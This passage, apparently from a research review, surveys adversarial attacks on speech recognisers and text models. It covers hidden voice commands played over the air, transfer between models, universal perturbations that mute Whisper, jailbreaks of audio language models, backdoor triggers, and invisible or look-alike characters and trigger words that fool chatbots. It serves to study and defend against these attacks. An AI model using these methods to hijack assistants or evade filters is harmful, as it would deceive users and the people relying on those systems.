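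The researchers played two commands in a large meeting room, 1.5 metres from an iPhone, and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the command and which of three loudspeakers they used. These rates are the share of words that Kaldi recognised correctly, not the share of attempts that produced the whole command.

Yakura and Sakuma hid each of three short phrases in a cello piece and a pop song, then played the results to DeepSpeech from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through a nearby FM radio. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech transcribed the exact phrase. For every combination of music and phrase, they found an example that succeeded in all ten plays from the loudspeaker and all ten from the radio.

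These perfect scores probably overstate the attack's reliability. The researchers played about 500 intermediate versions of each example in the test room and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all 20 plays about 12% of the time, so some of the selected examples may have perfect scores by chance. An attacker would also need access to the room to make the same selection.

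Schönherr and colleagues designed their attack on Kaldi to work without such access. In a laboratory about 8 by 7 metres, with the loudspeaker roughly 3 metres from the microphone, their best setting made Kaldi transcribe the exact target for 5 of 20 altered speech recordings. None succeeded when they raised the reverberation time from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds. Simulating longer echoes gave two successes at each reverberation time, but the perturbations were louder.

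They also compared simulations of rooms in general with simulations based on the actual laboratory, and concluded that the general version was clearly better. It had lower word error rates (WERs), but they count only a perfect transcript as a success, and by that standard each version succeeded with 6 of 60 recordings. The comparison therefore suggests that knowing the room gives an attacker little advantage, but not that it makes the attack worse.

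### A short chirp over live speech

The attacks on whole sentences supply their own song or speech, so the perturbation and the recording stay aligned. Li and colleagues instead made a half-second sound that changes how the system recognises what a person is saying at that moment. They optimised it over many recordings of the same word, random starting times and 218 measured impulse responses. They also penalised differences from a recording of birdsong, so that people might mistake the sound for a phone notification.

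In an office and an apartment, with the loudspeaker about 2.7 metres from the microphone, the sound produced the attacker's chosen command in 87% to 92% of attempts. In a car, the rate was 100% with the engine off and 78% while driving. Those tests used recorded speech. When four people spoke into a phone while a nearby laptop or a loudspeaker one metre away played the perturbation, the attack worked in 237 of 240 attempts. At five metres, the success rate for one person was 62%.

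The target was much simpler than a full speech recogniser because it could output only ten words, such as "yes", "stop" and "go". Li and colleagues also made DeepSpeech transcribe "kitchen lights off" as "unlock the door", but they describe this as a proof of concept. They found that the effect of a single short sound usually faded after two or three words.

| Attack | Model | Distance | Success | Loudness of the perturbation | Listeners who noticed something odd |
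|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | 1.5 m | 60–96% of words | SNR 1.3–1.7 dB | 65% |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | 100% for selected examples | SNR 0.2–13.4 dB | 32–56% |
| Schönherr and colleagues, main laboratory tests | Kaldi | about 3 m | 0–5 of 20 speech recordings | SNR 3.2–7.7 dB, averaged over short segments | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, indoor tests | Ten-word classifier | about 2.7 m | 87–92% | 50–55 dB, against about 60 dB for speech | not tested |

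### Why over-the-air perturbations are louder

A perturbation that has to work in many rooms is usually louder than one made for a single file, because it needs a larger margin and can't rely on fine details that an echo might cancel.

Yuan and colleagues used a much louder perturbation for their over-the-air attack than for their attack using audio files. When they fed a song containing a credit card payment command directly into Kaldi, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 15.8 decibels, so the perturbation had about 2.6% of the song's power. In the over-the-air version, the SNR was 1.7 decibels, so the perturbation had 68% of the song's power. That is about 26 times as much, though the researchers call it "slightly bigger". Between 15% and 28% of listeners, depending on the type of music, noticed something abnormal in the file versions, compared with 65% for the over-the-air versions.

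Most of those who noticed something did not suspect an attack. About 40% of listeners blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody identified a word of the command. Yakura and Sakuma's listeners made similar comments, and one compared the sound to a bad Skype connection. These perturbations were therefore inconspicuous to many people but still audible.

An attacker can also make a perturbation quieter by accepting a lower success rate. Yakura and Sakuma made their perturbations up to 6 decibels quieter by requiring success in only half of the plays. When Schönherr and colleagues used masking thresholds to hide the perturbation, the word error rate rose from 33% to 70% in their most detailed simulation, although two of 20 recordings still worked perfectly. When Li and colleagues prepared their sound for playback, it resembled birdsong less, because the power of its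 differences from the original birdsong increased roughly sixfold.

A louder perturbation does not always help an attack, because assistants may not respond to noisy requests. Wang and colleagues played genuine wake phrases mixed with white noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, Google's assistant responded to 70% of them, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. Many over-the-air examples have even lower ratios, though noise hidden in music may not affect an assistant the same way as white noise.

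### Printed pictures and altered road signs

Expectation over transformation came from research on images. Athalye and colleagues used it to design a 3D-printed turtle. The optimisation averaged over changes such as rotation, size, brightness and camera noise, rather than over impulse responses. According to Schönherr and colleagues, a classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle from almost every viewpoint.

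A road sign that is 80 pixels wide in a camera image at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 40 metres, so faint noise like that in the panda image would blur together. Viewing angle also distorts the shapes in a perturbation, and shadows change their brightness. Evtimov and colleagues therefore designed visible stickers for road signs. People may take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, much as they may take a perturbation in a song for bad reception.

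A sticker stays in place, so the attacker does not have to time anything, whereas a chirp that alters live speech has to play while the person is talking. A car approaching the sticker at 50 kilometres an hour covers 40 metres in about 2.9 seconds, and in that time a camera taking 30 frames a second records the sticker about 86 times.

Hidden commands in songs avoid most of this timing problem because the assistant only has to be listening. Yuan and colleagues suggest repeating the command several times in one song. If each repetition had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time.

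Attacks played as sound can also reach devices that an attack on a camera could not. Schönherr and colleagues put their loudspeaker under a table in two rooms and outside the open door of an office. None of the 20 examples worked perfectly from under the tables, but one worked from outside the office. Yakura and Sakuma argue that a hijacked public-address system could attack every smartphone in a business complex at once. Their radio test used one receiver in the same room as the microphone, so it does not show that one sound would work on many different devices.

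### Is sound the harder medium?

Chen and colleagues say there is less research on audio attacks than on image attacks mainly because both sound and speech recognisers are complex. The low success rates in *IMPERIO* seem to support the idea that attacks are harder in sound than in images. Echoes mix each moment of a recording with earlier ones, while a change of viewing angle mostly moves and stretches parts of a picture.

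The sentence attacks also differ from the image attacks in how much they have to produce. The turtle only had to produce one label, while an attack on Kaldi has to produce every word of a sentence. Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the image case because their model chose from ten labels. They succeeded around 90% of the time, while Schönherr and colleagues managed at most 5 of 20 at nearly the same distance. The two studies differ in other ways, including how loud the perturbations were, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to produce a whole sentence.

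Sound is easier to simulate in some respects. A single convolution captures most of a room's effect, and attackers can use databases of measured impulse responses. They can also choose when to play the sound and how often to repeat it. The results therefore show that it is hard to produce a chosen sentence in an unfamiliar room while keeping the perturbation quiet, but not that sound is harder to attack in general.

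### Tests on newer systems

Over-the-air tests from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models are still vulnerable, although many of the attacks had easier goals. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an untargeted attack, which did not have to produce a particular sentence. Smartphones recorded altered speech from a loudspeaker, and the word error rate (WER) was 78.23%. Unaltered speech played and recorded in the same way had a WER of 7.45%, so the playback itself was not the main cause of the errors. But the phones faced the loudspeaker, and the volume never changed.

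*AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports testing eight audio language models with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. At three metres, the attack succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, but this version made no attempt to disguise the sound. Including impulse responses in the optimisation greatly improved results on one model, and making the perturbation louder was not a substitute.

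*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) covers spoken instructions that overlap with ordinary speech. These instructions could still influence models from two to five metres away, though distance generally weakened the signal. Because they are actual speech, they do not depend on the fine details of a perturbation and should be less sensitive to echoes.

Some experiments use better recording conditions than a real device would have. For its tests outdoors and in a car, *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) used a professional microphone to find out how much a recording could preserve at best. It also used a recording app with all adjustable audio processing turned off. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a more ordinary set-up for playing adversarial music, with a consumer loudspeaker, a consumer microphone and an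 iPhone 12.

Commercial assistants have been harder to fool with adversarial examples. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried an attack designed for DeepSpeech, apparently Yakura and Sakuma's, on Siri, Google Home, Amazon Echo, Bixby and Cortana. It failed in all 50 attempts. The failures are weak evidence about the effect of the room, because commercial recognisers picked up only a few of the words even when the researchers uploaded the files directly.

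Their test of Devil's Whisper, an attack designed for commercial recognisers, is more informative. Google's and Microsoft's online services accepted all ten files, but none of the five assistants obeyed any of the files when they were played over the air. When the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into the same music at the same power, it worked every time, so the music was not drowning out the command. They suspect that the assistants' audio processing removed the perturbation. The assistants may also use different models from the online services.

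SMACK, the adversarial attack that worked best over the air in Wang and colleagues' tests, changes the rhythm and intonation of clear speech instead of adding noise. It worked in four of ten attempts on Google Home, three on Siri and one on Cortana. However, it can only produce transcripts that sound like the original words, such as "an iPhone is coming" for "typhoon is coming".

Several of the highest success rates against current models were measured only with digital files, including those for Liu and colleagues' one-second opening sound and for the attack on the encoders of audio language models. G and colleagues' attacks on Whisper altered the features inside the software, which no loudspeaker can do directly. None of these results measures how well the attacks would work in a room.

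## Attacking a recogniser whose internals are unknown

Most of the attacks on speech recognisers described so far used gradients computed from the recogniser's own parameters. The makers of commercial assistants keep those parameters private, so an attacker needs a method that works without them. One method, called transfer, is to make an adversarial example on a freely available model and hope that it also works on the target. Another is to send the target many slightly different sounds and use its answers to improve the next attempt. A universal perturbation addresses a different problem, which is that the attacker may not know what the victim is going to say.

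### Transfer between image classifiers

An attacker can alter a photograph until a classifier on their own computer mislabels it, then submit it to a company's online service, which may mislabel it too. Abdullah and colleagues call this transfer a cornerstone of most attacks on images, because researchers have observed it even between very different classifiers. One hypothesis is that every classifier gets such a large range of possible inputs wrong that any two classifiers' ranges overlap considerably.

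Adversarial images commonly transfer from one model to another mainly when the attacker will accept any wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that these untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted ones made with existing methods almost never kept the attacker's chosen label on a second model. Optimising against several models at once improved the results. Later success rates for chosen labels range from just over 30%, on a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels, to 100% between very simple models, so there is no single image figure to compare with results for targeted attacks on speech.

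### Two experiments with opposite results

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same audiobooks with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They then picked 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on them with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 altered recordings that fooled the copy used to make them.

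None of the altered recordings produced the target phrase on any other copy of the network, and the phrase did not appear among the ten likeliest transcripts. The researchers then trained more copies with matching seeds, but the recordings still did not transfer. Graphics cards introduce small random differences during training, so even networks with the same seed end up different. A second attack, which could change each sample by up to 5%, produced more than 239,000 altered recordings, which also failed to transfer.

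The experiment was smaller than the figure of 17,243 recordings suggests, because many of them are snapshots from the same attempt and there were only 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. Even so, failure on all 1,078 combinations is strong evidence that this attack does not work on this recogniser.

In a survey written at about the same time, Chen and colleagues got a different result. They started from the same kind of attack on DeepSpeech but hid the phrases in a two-second clip of a song. They also borrowed two measures from Yakura and Sakuma's over-the-air attack, adding random noise during the optimisation and restricting the perturbation to a band of frequencies. They saved a version every ten steps and tried all those that worked on the original model on two later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service:

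| Phrase | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft, programming interface | Microsoft, web page | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 | 90 of 141 | 4.9–12.2 dB |
| "How is the weather" | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 | 71 of 78 | 5.1–6.2 dB |
| "Open the front door" | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 | 11 of 59 | 5.3–8.5 dB |
| "Open the website" | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 | 3 of 69 | 3.9–7.3 dB |
| "Turn off the light" | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 | 69 of 92 | 4.9–9.3 dB |

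Every row comes from successive snapshots of one altered song clip, so these fractions don't measure an attacker's chances of success. The researchers tried ten phrases, and only these five transferred. The others produced fragments, such as "one one" for "call nine one one". For Microsoft's programming interface, they also counted a success if the phrase appeared in any of the five most likely transcripts, whereas an assistant would normally act on only one.

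### Is loudness the difference?

Chen and colleagues' perturbations were loud. The perturbation had 41% of the song's power at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the table and 6% at the highest.

There is some evidence that louder perturbations transfer more often. In another experiment, Abdullah and colleagues chose targets that DeepSpeech already ranked as likely transcripts. If the correct transcript was "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was DeepSpeech's second-ranked transcript, quiet perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. For the third-ranked transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues explain that a louder perturbation can raise the first network's confidence in the target, so a second network can differ slightly and still produce the same transcript.

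But loudness cannot be the whole explanation. The files for "Turn off the light" never worked on either later version of DeepSpeech but usually worked on Microsoft's service. Abdullah and colleagues' louder attack also failed on unrelated phrases, but they give no SNR for it, so it may still have been quieter than Chen and colleagues' attack.

The more lenient scoring does not explain the gap either, since Abdullah and colleagues searched ten candidate transcripts and found nothing. The choice of a song might matter more, because an attacker who alters speech has to suppress the existing words as well as add new ones, and a second recogniser may still transcribe some of the original words.

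Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the earlier examples fitted one network too closely. Adding random noise during optimisation discourages this, and they note that it had already helped altered songs made using Kaldi to work on iFlytek, a commercial recogniser. They also compared when each letter of "weather" occurred in their altered clips and in ordinary synthetic speech. The timing was more natural in one- and two-second clips than in four-second ones, and the two-second clips gave the best results.

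This suggests the examples that transferred contained something closer to a real pronunciation, which a listener might also hear. The transfer experiment had no listening test, so some of these recordings could be faint speech under music rather than adversarial examples in the strict sense.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Standard attacks on DeepSpeech do not transfer unrelated phrases, but an attacker who accepts a loud perturbation and optimises for robustness can make a commercial service recognise some phrases. Neither study varied loudness, robustness and the type of recording separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

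### Why whole sentences transfer badly

In their 2022 follow-up, Abdullah et al. looked for the causes by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed. They therefore built a much simpler recogniser with about 250,000 parameters, which spelled out single spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five identical copies of each version and measured how often a chosen digit transferred between them:

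| Version of the simple recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned features instead of hand-designed ones | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a string of characters | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

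The attack had no limit on loudness, so these rates are probably higher than a quiet attack would achieve.

The low rate for pictures indicates that sound itself was not the obstacle. It is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, though, because the researchers turned each picture into a single row of 16,384 numbers and processed it as if it were a recording. Replacing the string of characters with a single label produced the largest improvement, and it made the recogniser work much like an image classifier.

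The fall from 42% to 4% may simply reflect the need for all four digits to transfer. If each digit had an independent 42% chance, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ of the time, or about 3%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance of success can shrink as a command gets longer, which suggests that short commands are the more realistic threat.

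Abdullah et al. predicted that real recognisers would remain resistant, because they need large vocabularies and must produce whole sentences. But the study also found that recurrent networks and hand-designed features hinder transfer, and many newer recognisers have neither.

### Models that learned from similar recordings

wav2vec 2.0 has neither, and it also goes through self-supervised pretraining. The network first learns from recordings without transcripts, by predicting hidden parts of the sound from the rest. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

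Olivier and Raj found that targeted examples transferred partially between two wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The word error rate (WER) against the attacker's sentence was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. Between recognisers of other types it was 86% or more, so hardly any of the attacker's sentence appeared in the transcript.

Hadi Abdullah, who had led both studies that found little transfer, then joined them for a larger test. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, altered 85 audiobook recordings, giving each a target sentence of similar length. They made several changes to help the examples transfer:

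- They optimised each perturbation against two different pretrained models at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.
- They ran 10,000 steps and kept the version that worked best on a third model.
- They left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the perturbation could not depend on any one part.

The average SNR was 30 decibels, so the perturbation had only a thousandth of the speech's power. The researchers then tried the same files on 12 other models:

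| Models attacked | Share of the target's words produced | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of audiobook data | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other or more varied data | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate against the target, not the proportion of perfect transcripts. Even the best result, 81%, leaves about one error for every five words. An assistant might still act on some imperfect commands, but it would ignore many of them.

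These results show that a perturbation does not have to be loud to transfer if the two models have learned in similar ways. At the same 30 decibels, perturbations hardly transferred to the models without such pretraining.

The models in the table also differ in design and accuracy, so the researchers compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining. Targeted examples transferred partially among the pretrained versions but not from them to the versions without pretraining. The latter made more transcription errors, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers added pretrained versions fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of speech, which were about as inaccurate or worse. These were still vulnerable to examples from other pretrained models, although examples made on them transferred poorly. Pretraining therefore seems necessary for this kind of transfer but not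 sufficient.

Olivier and colleagues propose that pretrained models share more features than models trained only to transcribe. Speech contains a lot of redundant information, so two transcription-only models can rely on different parts of it. A network that has to predict the sound itself must learn far more of those parts, so two such networks are likely to have more in common. The researchers did not measure this overlap directly because that would be difficult.

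They did test the related idea that a more precise target needs more shared features. On an image classifier with ten labels, over 30% of targeted examples transferred when the attacker chose only the top label. As the attacker also chose the second label, the third and so on, the rate fell towards 10%, which the paper treats as chance level. The attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the original classifier.

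They then tried a less precise speech target. Using five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. This attack transferred 18% of the time, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had never transferred a complete, unrelated phrase. Much of the apparent difference between images and speech therefore comes from comparing attacks that target a single label with attacks that target a whole sentence.

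### Ruining a transcript is easier

An untargeted attack succeeds on a second model if it causes any mistake, even one the first model didn't make. But transfer between unrelated recognisers can still be weak. In Olivier and Raj's tests at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, perturbations made on a recurrent recogniser raised a transformer's word error rate from 4% to 34%, while perturbations made on a transformer raised a recurrent recogniser's only from 5% to 14%.

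Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were much more vulnerable. Olivier and Raj made perturbations using only the public wav2vec 2.0 network, before any training to transcribe. They altered each recording to move the network's internal representation of it as far as possible from the original. At 30 decibels, this raised the WER of one fine-tuned version from 3.5% to 48.8%, but the larger wav2vec 2.0 model was almost unaffected.

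Many organisations build private recognisers by fine-tuning a public model, especially for languages other than English. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how well keeping the fine-tuned model private protects it from attack. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, each on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech. The attacker had only the public model and never sent anything to the private one. For each recording, the attack took 50 gradient steps to make the public model's transcript as wrong as possible while keeping the SNR at 27 decibels or more.

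Under attack, the average WER of the private models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Individual results ranged from 68% for one version of Whisper in Polish to 110% for another in Arabic. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech lowered the WER under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

The perturbation had about 1/500 of the speech's power. Nafez and colleagues used formulas instead of listeners to judge how noticeable it was. The intelligibility score was nearly perfect, but the sound-quality score was only 3.0 out of a possible 4.5. Nafez and colleagues describe a steady hiss that people may hear faintly between words, so the perturbation is better described as inconspicuous than as indistinguishable from the original.

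The kind of mistake depended on the recogniser. Models that predict characters frame by frame tended to break words into malformed fragments. Whisper sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the speech. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit thanking people for watching. Fluent errors like this are harder for a reader to notice than garbled fragments.

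### A defence against the public model

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed recordings to the training data along with their correct transcripts. Normally, the developer makes the perturbations on the model in training. Nafez and colleagues reasoned that an attacker without access to the private model will use the public one, so they made half of their training perturbations on the public model alone. For the other half, they combined gradients from both models. The complete loss has three parts:

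loss = L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · D

Here f is the private model, x is the clean recording, y is its transcript and δ is the perturbation. The first two parts train the model to transcribe clean and perturbed speech. D is the average squared difference between the private model's internal representation of the perturbed recording and the public model's representation of the clean one. Keeping D small stops the perturbation from greatly changing how the network represents the recording.

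The defence lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. It also raised the WER on clean speech slightly, from 16.4% to 18.9%. For the medium-sized Whisper model, each pass through the training data took 5.2 hours instead of 25 minutes. Cleaning the sound with a noise-removal program before transcription worked less well, leaving the WER under attack above 60% in both languages tested.

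But the researchers have published their code, so an attacker may know about the defence. Such an attacker could fine-tune a public model in the same way and make perturbations on the result. Nafez and colleagues tested this on two of the protected models in Polish and Portuguese, along with attackers who knew even more:

| What the attacker has | WER of the protected models |
|---|---|
| The public model | 22–33% |
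| The defence method and different training data | 41–49% |
| The defence method and the same training data | 45–53% |
| Full access to the protected model | 55–61% |

Attackers who knew the method but had different data raised the WER to 43.1% with the new defence, averaged over three models in the two languages. Standard adversarial training did almost as well against them, at 45.0%, and the two defences were about equal against attackers with full access. The new defence therefore outperforms standard adversarial training mainly against attackers who use the public model as it is. Even in the worst case, though, the protected models did much better than unprotected ones attacked through the public model.

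The tests used digital files and a separate perturbation for each recording. Nafez and colleagues did not try to make the recogniser output chosen sentences, so the 92.6% figure measures disruption and does not show that an attacker could issue commands to a private recogniser.

### Learning from the target's answers

If a recogniser returns scores along with its transcript, an attacker can use them to estimate the gradient one sound sample at a time. For a two-second recording, one full gradient takes about 32,000 queries, and an attack may need hundreds or thousands of steps. Input size does not generally make speech harder to attack than images, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has more values than a two-second recording. Chen and colleagues suggest that the large number of samples makes image methods demanding to use on sound, but they compare speech with digit pictures of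 only 784 pixels.

Alzantot and colleagues showed that a genetic algorithm could attack a network that recognised single words without computing gradients. Olivier and Raj tried the same method on full recognisers. They found it too difficult to make the recognisers output chosen sentences, so they tried only to cause errors. After 2,000 rounds at an SNR of 20 decibels, the WER had risen by only 8 to 20 percentage points. The strongest recogniser's WER rose from 2.9% to 11.1%, which left most of the words intact.

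Attackers can use their queries more efficiently by training a surrogate, a local model that imitates the target. They send recordings to the target, train the surrogate on the transcripts it returns, and then use the surrogate to make adversarial examples for attacking the target. Chen and colleagues note that a few hundred queries were enough to build a useful surrogate in some image studies. Speech recognisers need much more training data, so a surrogate built from a limited number of queries imitates the target less closely.

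Devil's Whisper (2020) first trained a surrogate on the target's answers, but adversarial examples made on the surrogate rarely worked on the target. It then combined the surrogate with a large open-source recogniser. The surrogate supplied information about the particular target, while the larger model presumably captured speech in general better. Using the published code, Chen and colleagues took only 100 steps to make altered recordings for "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house" that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's online services. Those recordings were digital files, however, and in Wang and colleagues' 2023 test, none of the five assistants responded to Devil's Whisper recordings played aloud.

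Kenansville, an attack published by Abdullah and colleagues in 2021, needs neither a surrogate nor gradients. It splits a recording into its frequencies, removes the weakest ones and rebuilds the audio from the rest. Listeners barely notice the loss, but recognisers may rely on the removed components. The attack takes seconds and does not depend on the target's design, but it can only cause errors, not make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose.

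Olivier and Raj found that Kenansville barely changed the WER of any recogniser they tested at SNRs above 20 decibels, and below that level people could easily hear the distortion. They caution that the original study used different recordings and another measure of distortion. Its published examples also had poorer sound quality than the audiobooks in their test, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise.

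### One sound for many recordings

All these methods normally produce a new perturbation for each recording, which is impractical if the victim is about to speak. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation by minimising the average loss over many recordings, much as an over-the-air attack minimises it over many rooms. This perturbation is somewhat less effective on each recording, but the attacker can reuse it.

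Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, made a quiet perturbation that caused DeepSpeech to mistranscribe most recordings. It also worked to a significant extent on a recogniser with a different design, which they had not used in making the perturbation. Like most successful transfer attacks in speech, this one was untargeted.

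Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, exploited the special token that Whisper produces at the end of a transcript. They optimised a single 0.64-second sound to make Whisper produce that token first. When they put this sound before recordings, Whisper returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of them, as if nobody had spoken.

Whisper can either transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English, depending on a setting that the software supplies separately from the audio. In *Controlling Whisper* (2024), Raina and Gales added a short sound to the audio that made Whisper translate even when it was set to transcribe. The attack worked without access to the setting.

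Both attacks on Whisper used its public parameters. With a universal sound, the attacker does not need to know the speech in advance, but still needs the model or a closely related one. Nafez and colleagues' results suggest that private versions of Whisper could also be vulnerable to such sounds, but the researchers tested only perturbations made for individual recordings.

A backdoor, like a universal perturbation, can let one sound change the output for many recordings. An attacker making a universal perturbation has to search for a sound that the model already gets wrong, but one who plants a backdoor can choose almost any trigger, even a particular person's voice.

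## Attacks on words and meaning in dialogue systems

An attacker who targets a chatbot through typed messages has to change the characters or words, because there is no audio in which to hide a perturbation. A reader may notice the change. It may also alter what the message means, in which case a different reply from the chatbot would be correct.

### Why a word cannot change slightly

Colour values in an ordinary image file are also discrete, with 256 possible levels, but neighbouring levels look almost the same, so nobody will notice if an attacker changes a pixel from 120 to 121. A language model also numbers the words in its vocabulary, but words with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings. Adding a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a person looking at a picture of a panda will still recognise it after one pixel changes.

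The model represents each word as a vector. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust that vector gradually, but the result usually lies between real words. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, encountered this problem with a chatbot trained on technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They collected 500 replies that the chatbot had given to ordinary messages and searched for inputs that would produce them again. When they allowed mixtures of words, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, they found an input for 63.4% of the replies. None of these inputs worked after they replaced each mixture with the word that had the largest share.

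The next search used whole words throughout. For one position in the sentence, the program used the gradient to pick 100 promising words, tried them all, kept the best and moved on to the next position. This search found inputs for 82.8% of the replies, so the gaps between words make an attack harder to compute but don't prevent it.

### One sentence, six changes

Suppose a customer writes "Do not cancel my order" to a shop's chatbot, and an attacker can change the message on its way:

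| Change | New message | What a reader notices | Has the correct response changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Do not cancel my purchase | Nothing, without the original for comparison | No |
| Typo | Do not cancle my order | A spelling mistake | No |
| One different letter | Do now cancel my order | Slightly odd wording | Yes, it is now the opposite |
| Paraphrase | Please keep my order as it is | Nothing, without the original for comparison | Perhaps, since it may also rule out a new delivery date |
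| Invisible character inside "not" | Do not cancel my order | Nothing | No |
| Look-alike letter in "cancel" | Do not cancel my order | Nothing | No |

An attacker who limits the change to each pixel can usually assume that a panda will still look like a panda. Limiting the number of changed letters doesn't ensure that a sentence keeps its meaning. Misspelling "cancel" as "cancle" puts two letters in the wrong place but leaves the meaning intact. Changing one letter in "Do not cancel my order" to make "Do now cancel my order" reverses the request, so a chatbot that then cancels the order has understood the message correctly.

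Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a message's meaning. A thesaurus may list "command" as a synonym for "order", but "Do not cancel my command" makes little sense to a shop. The synonym and the paraphrase are inconspicuous at best, because anyone who saw the original would notice the difference. Only the last two changes preserve both the message's appearance and its meaning.

### Characters that readers cannot see

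Computers store text as numerical codes. Some characters are invisible on the screen, and others, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", have different codes but look alike in most fonts. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used such characters to attack translation systems, filters for abusive language and other text models. When they replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic one, Google Translate's Russian output changed from the company's name to the word for "father".

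"Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" tested four kinds of change to text: invisible characters, look-alike characters, control codes that reorder characters on the screen, and control codes that erase them from it. A genetic algorithm searched for effective changes using only the model's outputs, which took about seven minutes per sentence for one translation model. All eight models tested, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds. Three edits made most of the models practically useless.

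One model gave a 99.8% probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud." contradicted each other. After Boucher and colleagues added a few invisible characters, the probability fell to 0.3%. This was a mistake, because even a person who could see the added codes would still read the same two sentences.

The change in display order is different because the person and the model receive different content, as with an ultrasonic command or a picture hidden in a resized image. A reader saw "Send money to account 1234", but the stored text contained the digits 4321 and a code that displayed them backwards. The French translation gave the account number as 4321, which was correct for the text the model received.

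Look-alike letters can work in an attack without matching the originals perfectly. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that visually similar characters greatly reduced the performance of several language systems but affected people mildly or not at all. In tests for *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact in text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

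A spammer or abuser writes the whole message and wants people to understand it without a filter catching it. Attacking a chatbot's user is harder, because the attacker first has to get altered text into the conversation, for instance by having the user paste it from a web page.

### A few words that work on many inputs

An attacker who does not mind visible changes can look for words that fool a model whatever text surrounds them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, made such triggers, which are the text equivalent of a universal perturbation. They started with a repeated word such as "the" and estimated how much each possible replacement would change the average loss over a batch of texts:

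change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the vector of the current word, e′ is the vector of a possible replacement and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the attacker's target. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with e = (1, 0) and ∇L = (2, −1). A replacement at (0, 0) would change the loss by about −2, and one at (0, 2) by about −4, so the second looks better. One gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary. The program then tests the best candidates on the model, because the ranking is based on estimates.

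Adding three unrelated words, "zoning tapping fiennes", to film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The researchers had excluded words that express an opinion, so the trigger could not work simply by adding criticism.

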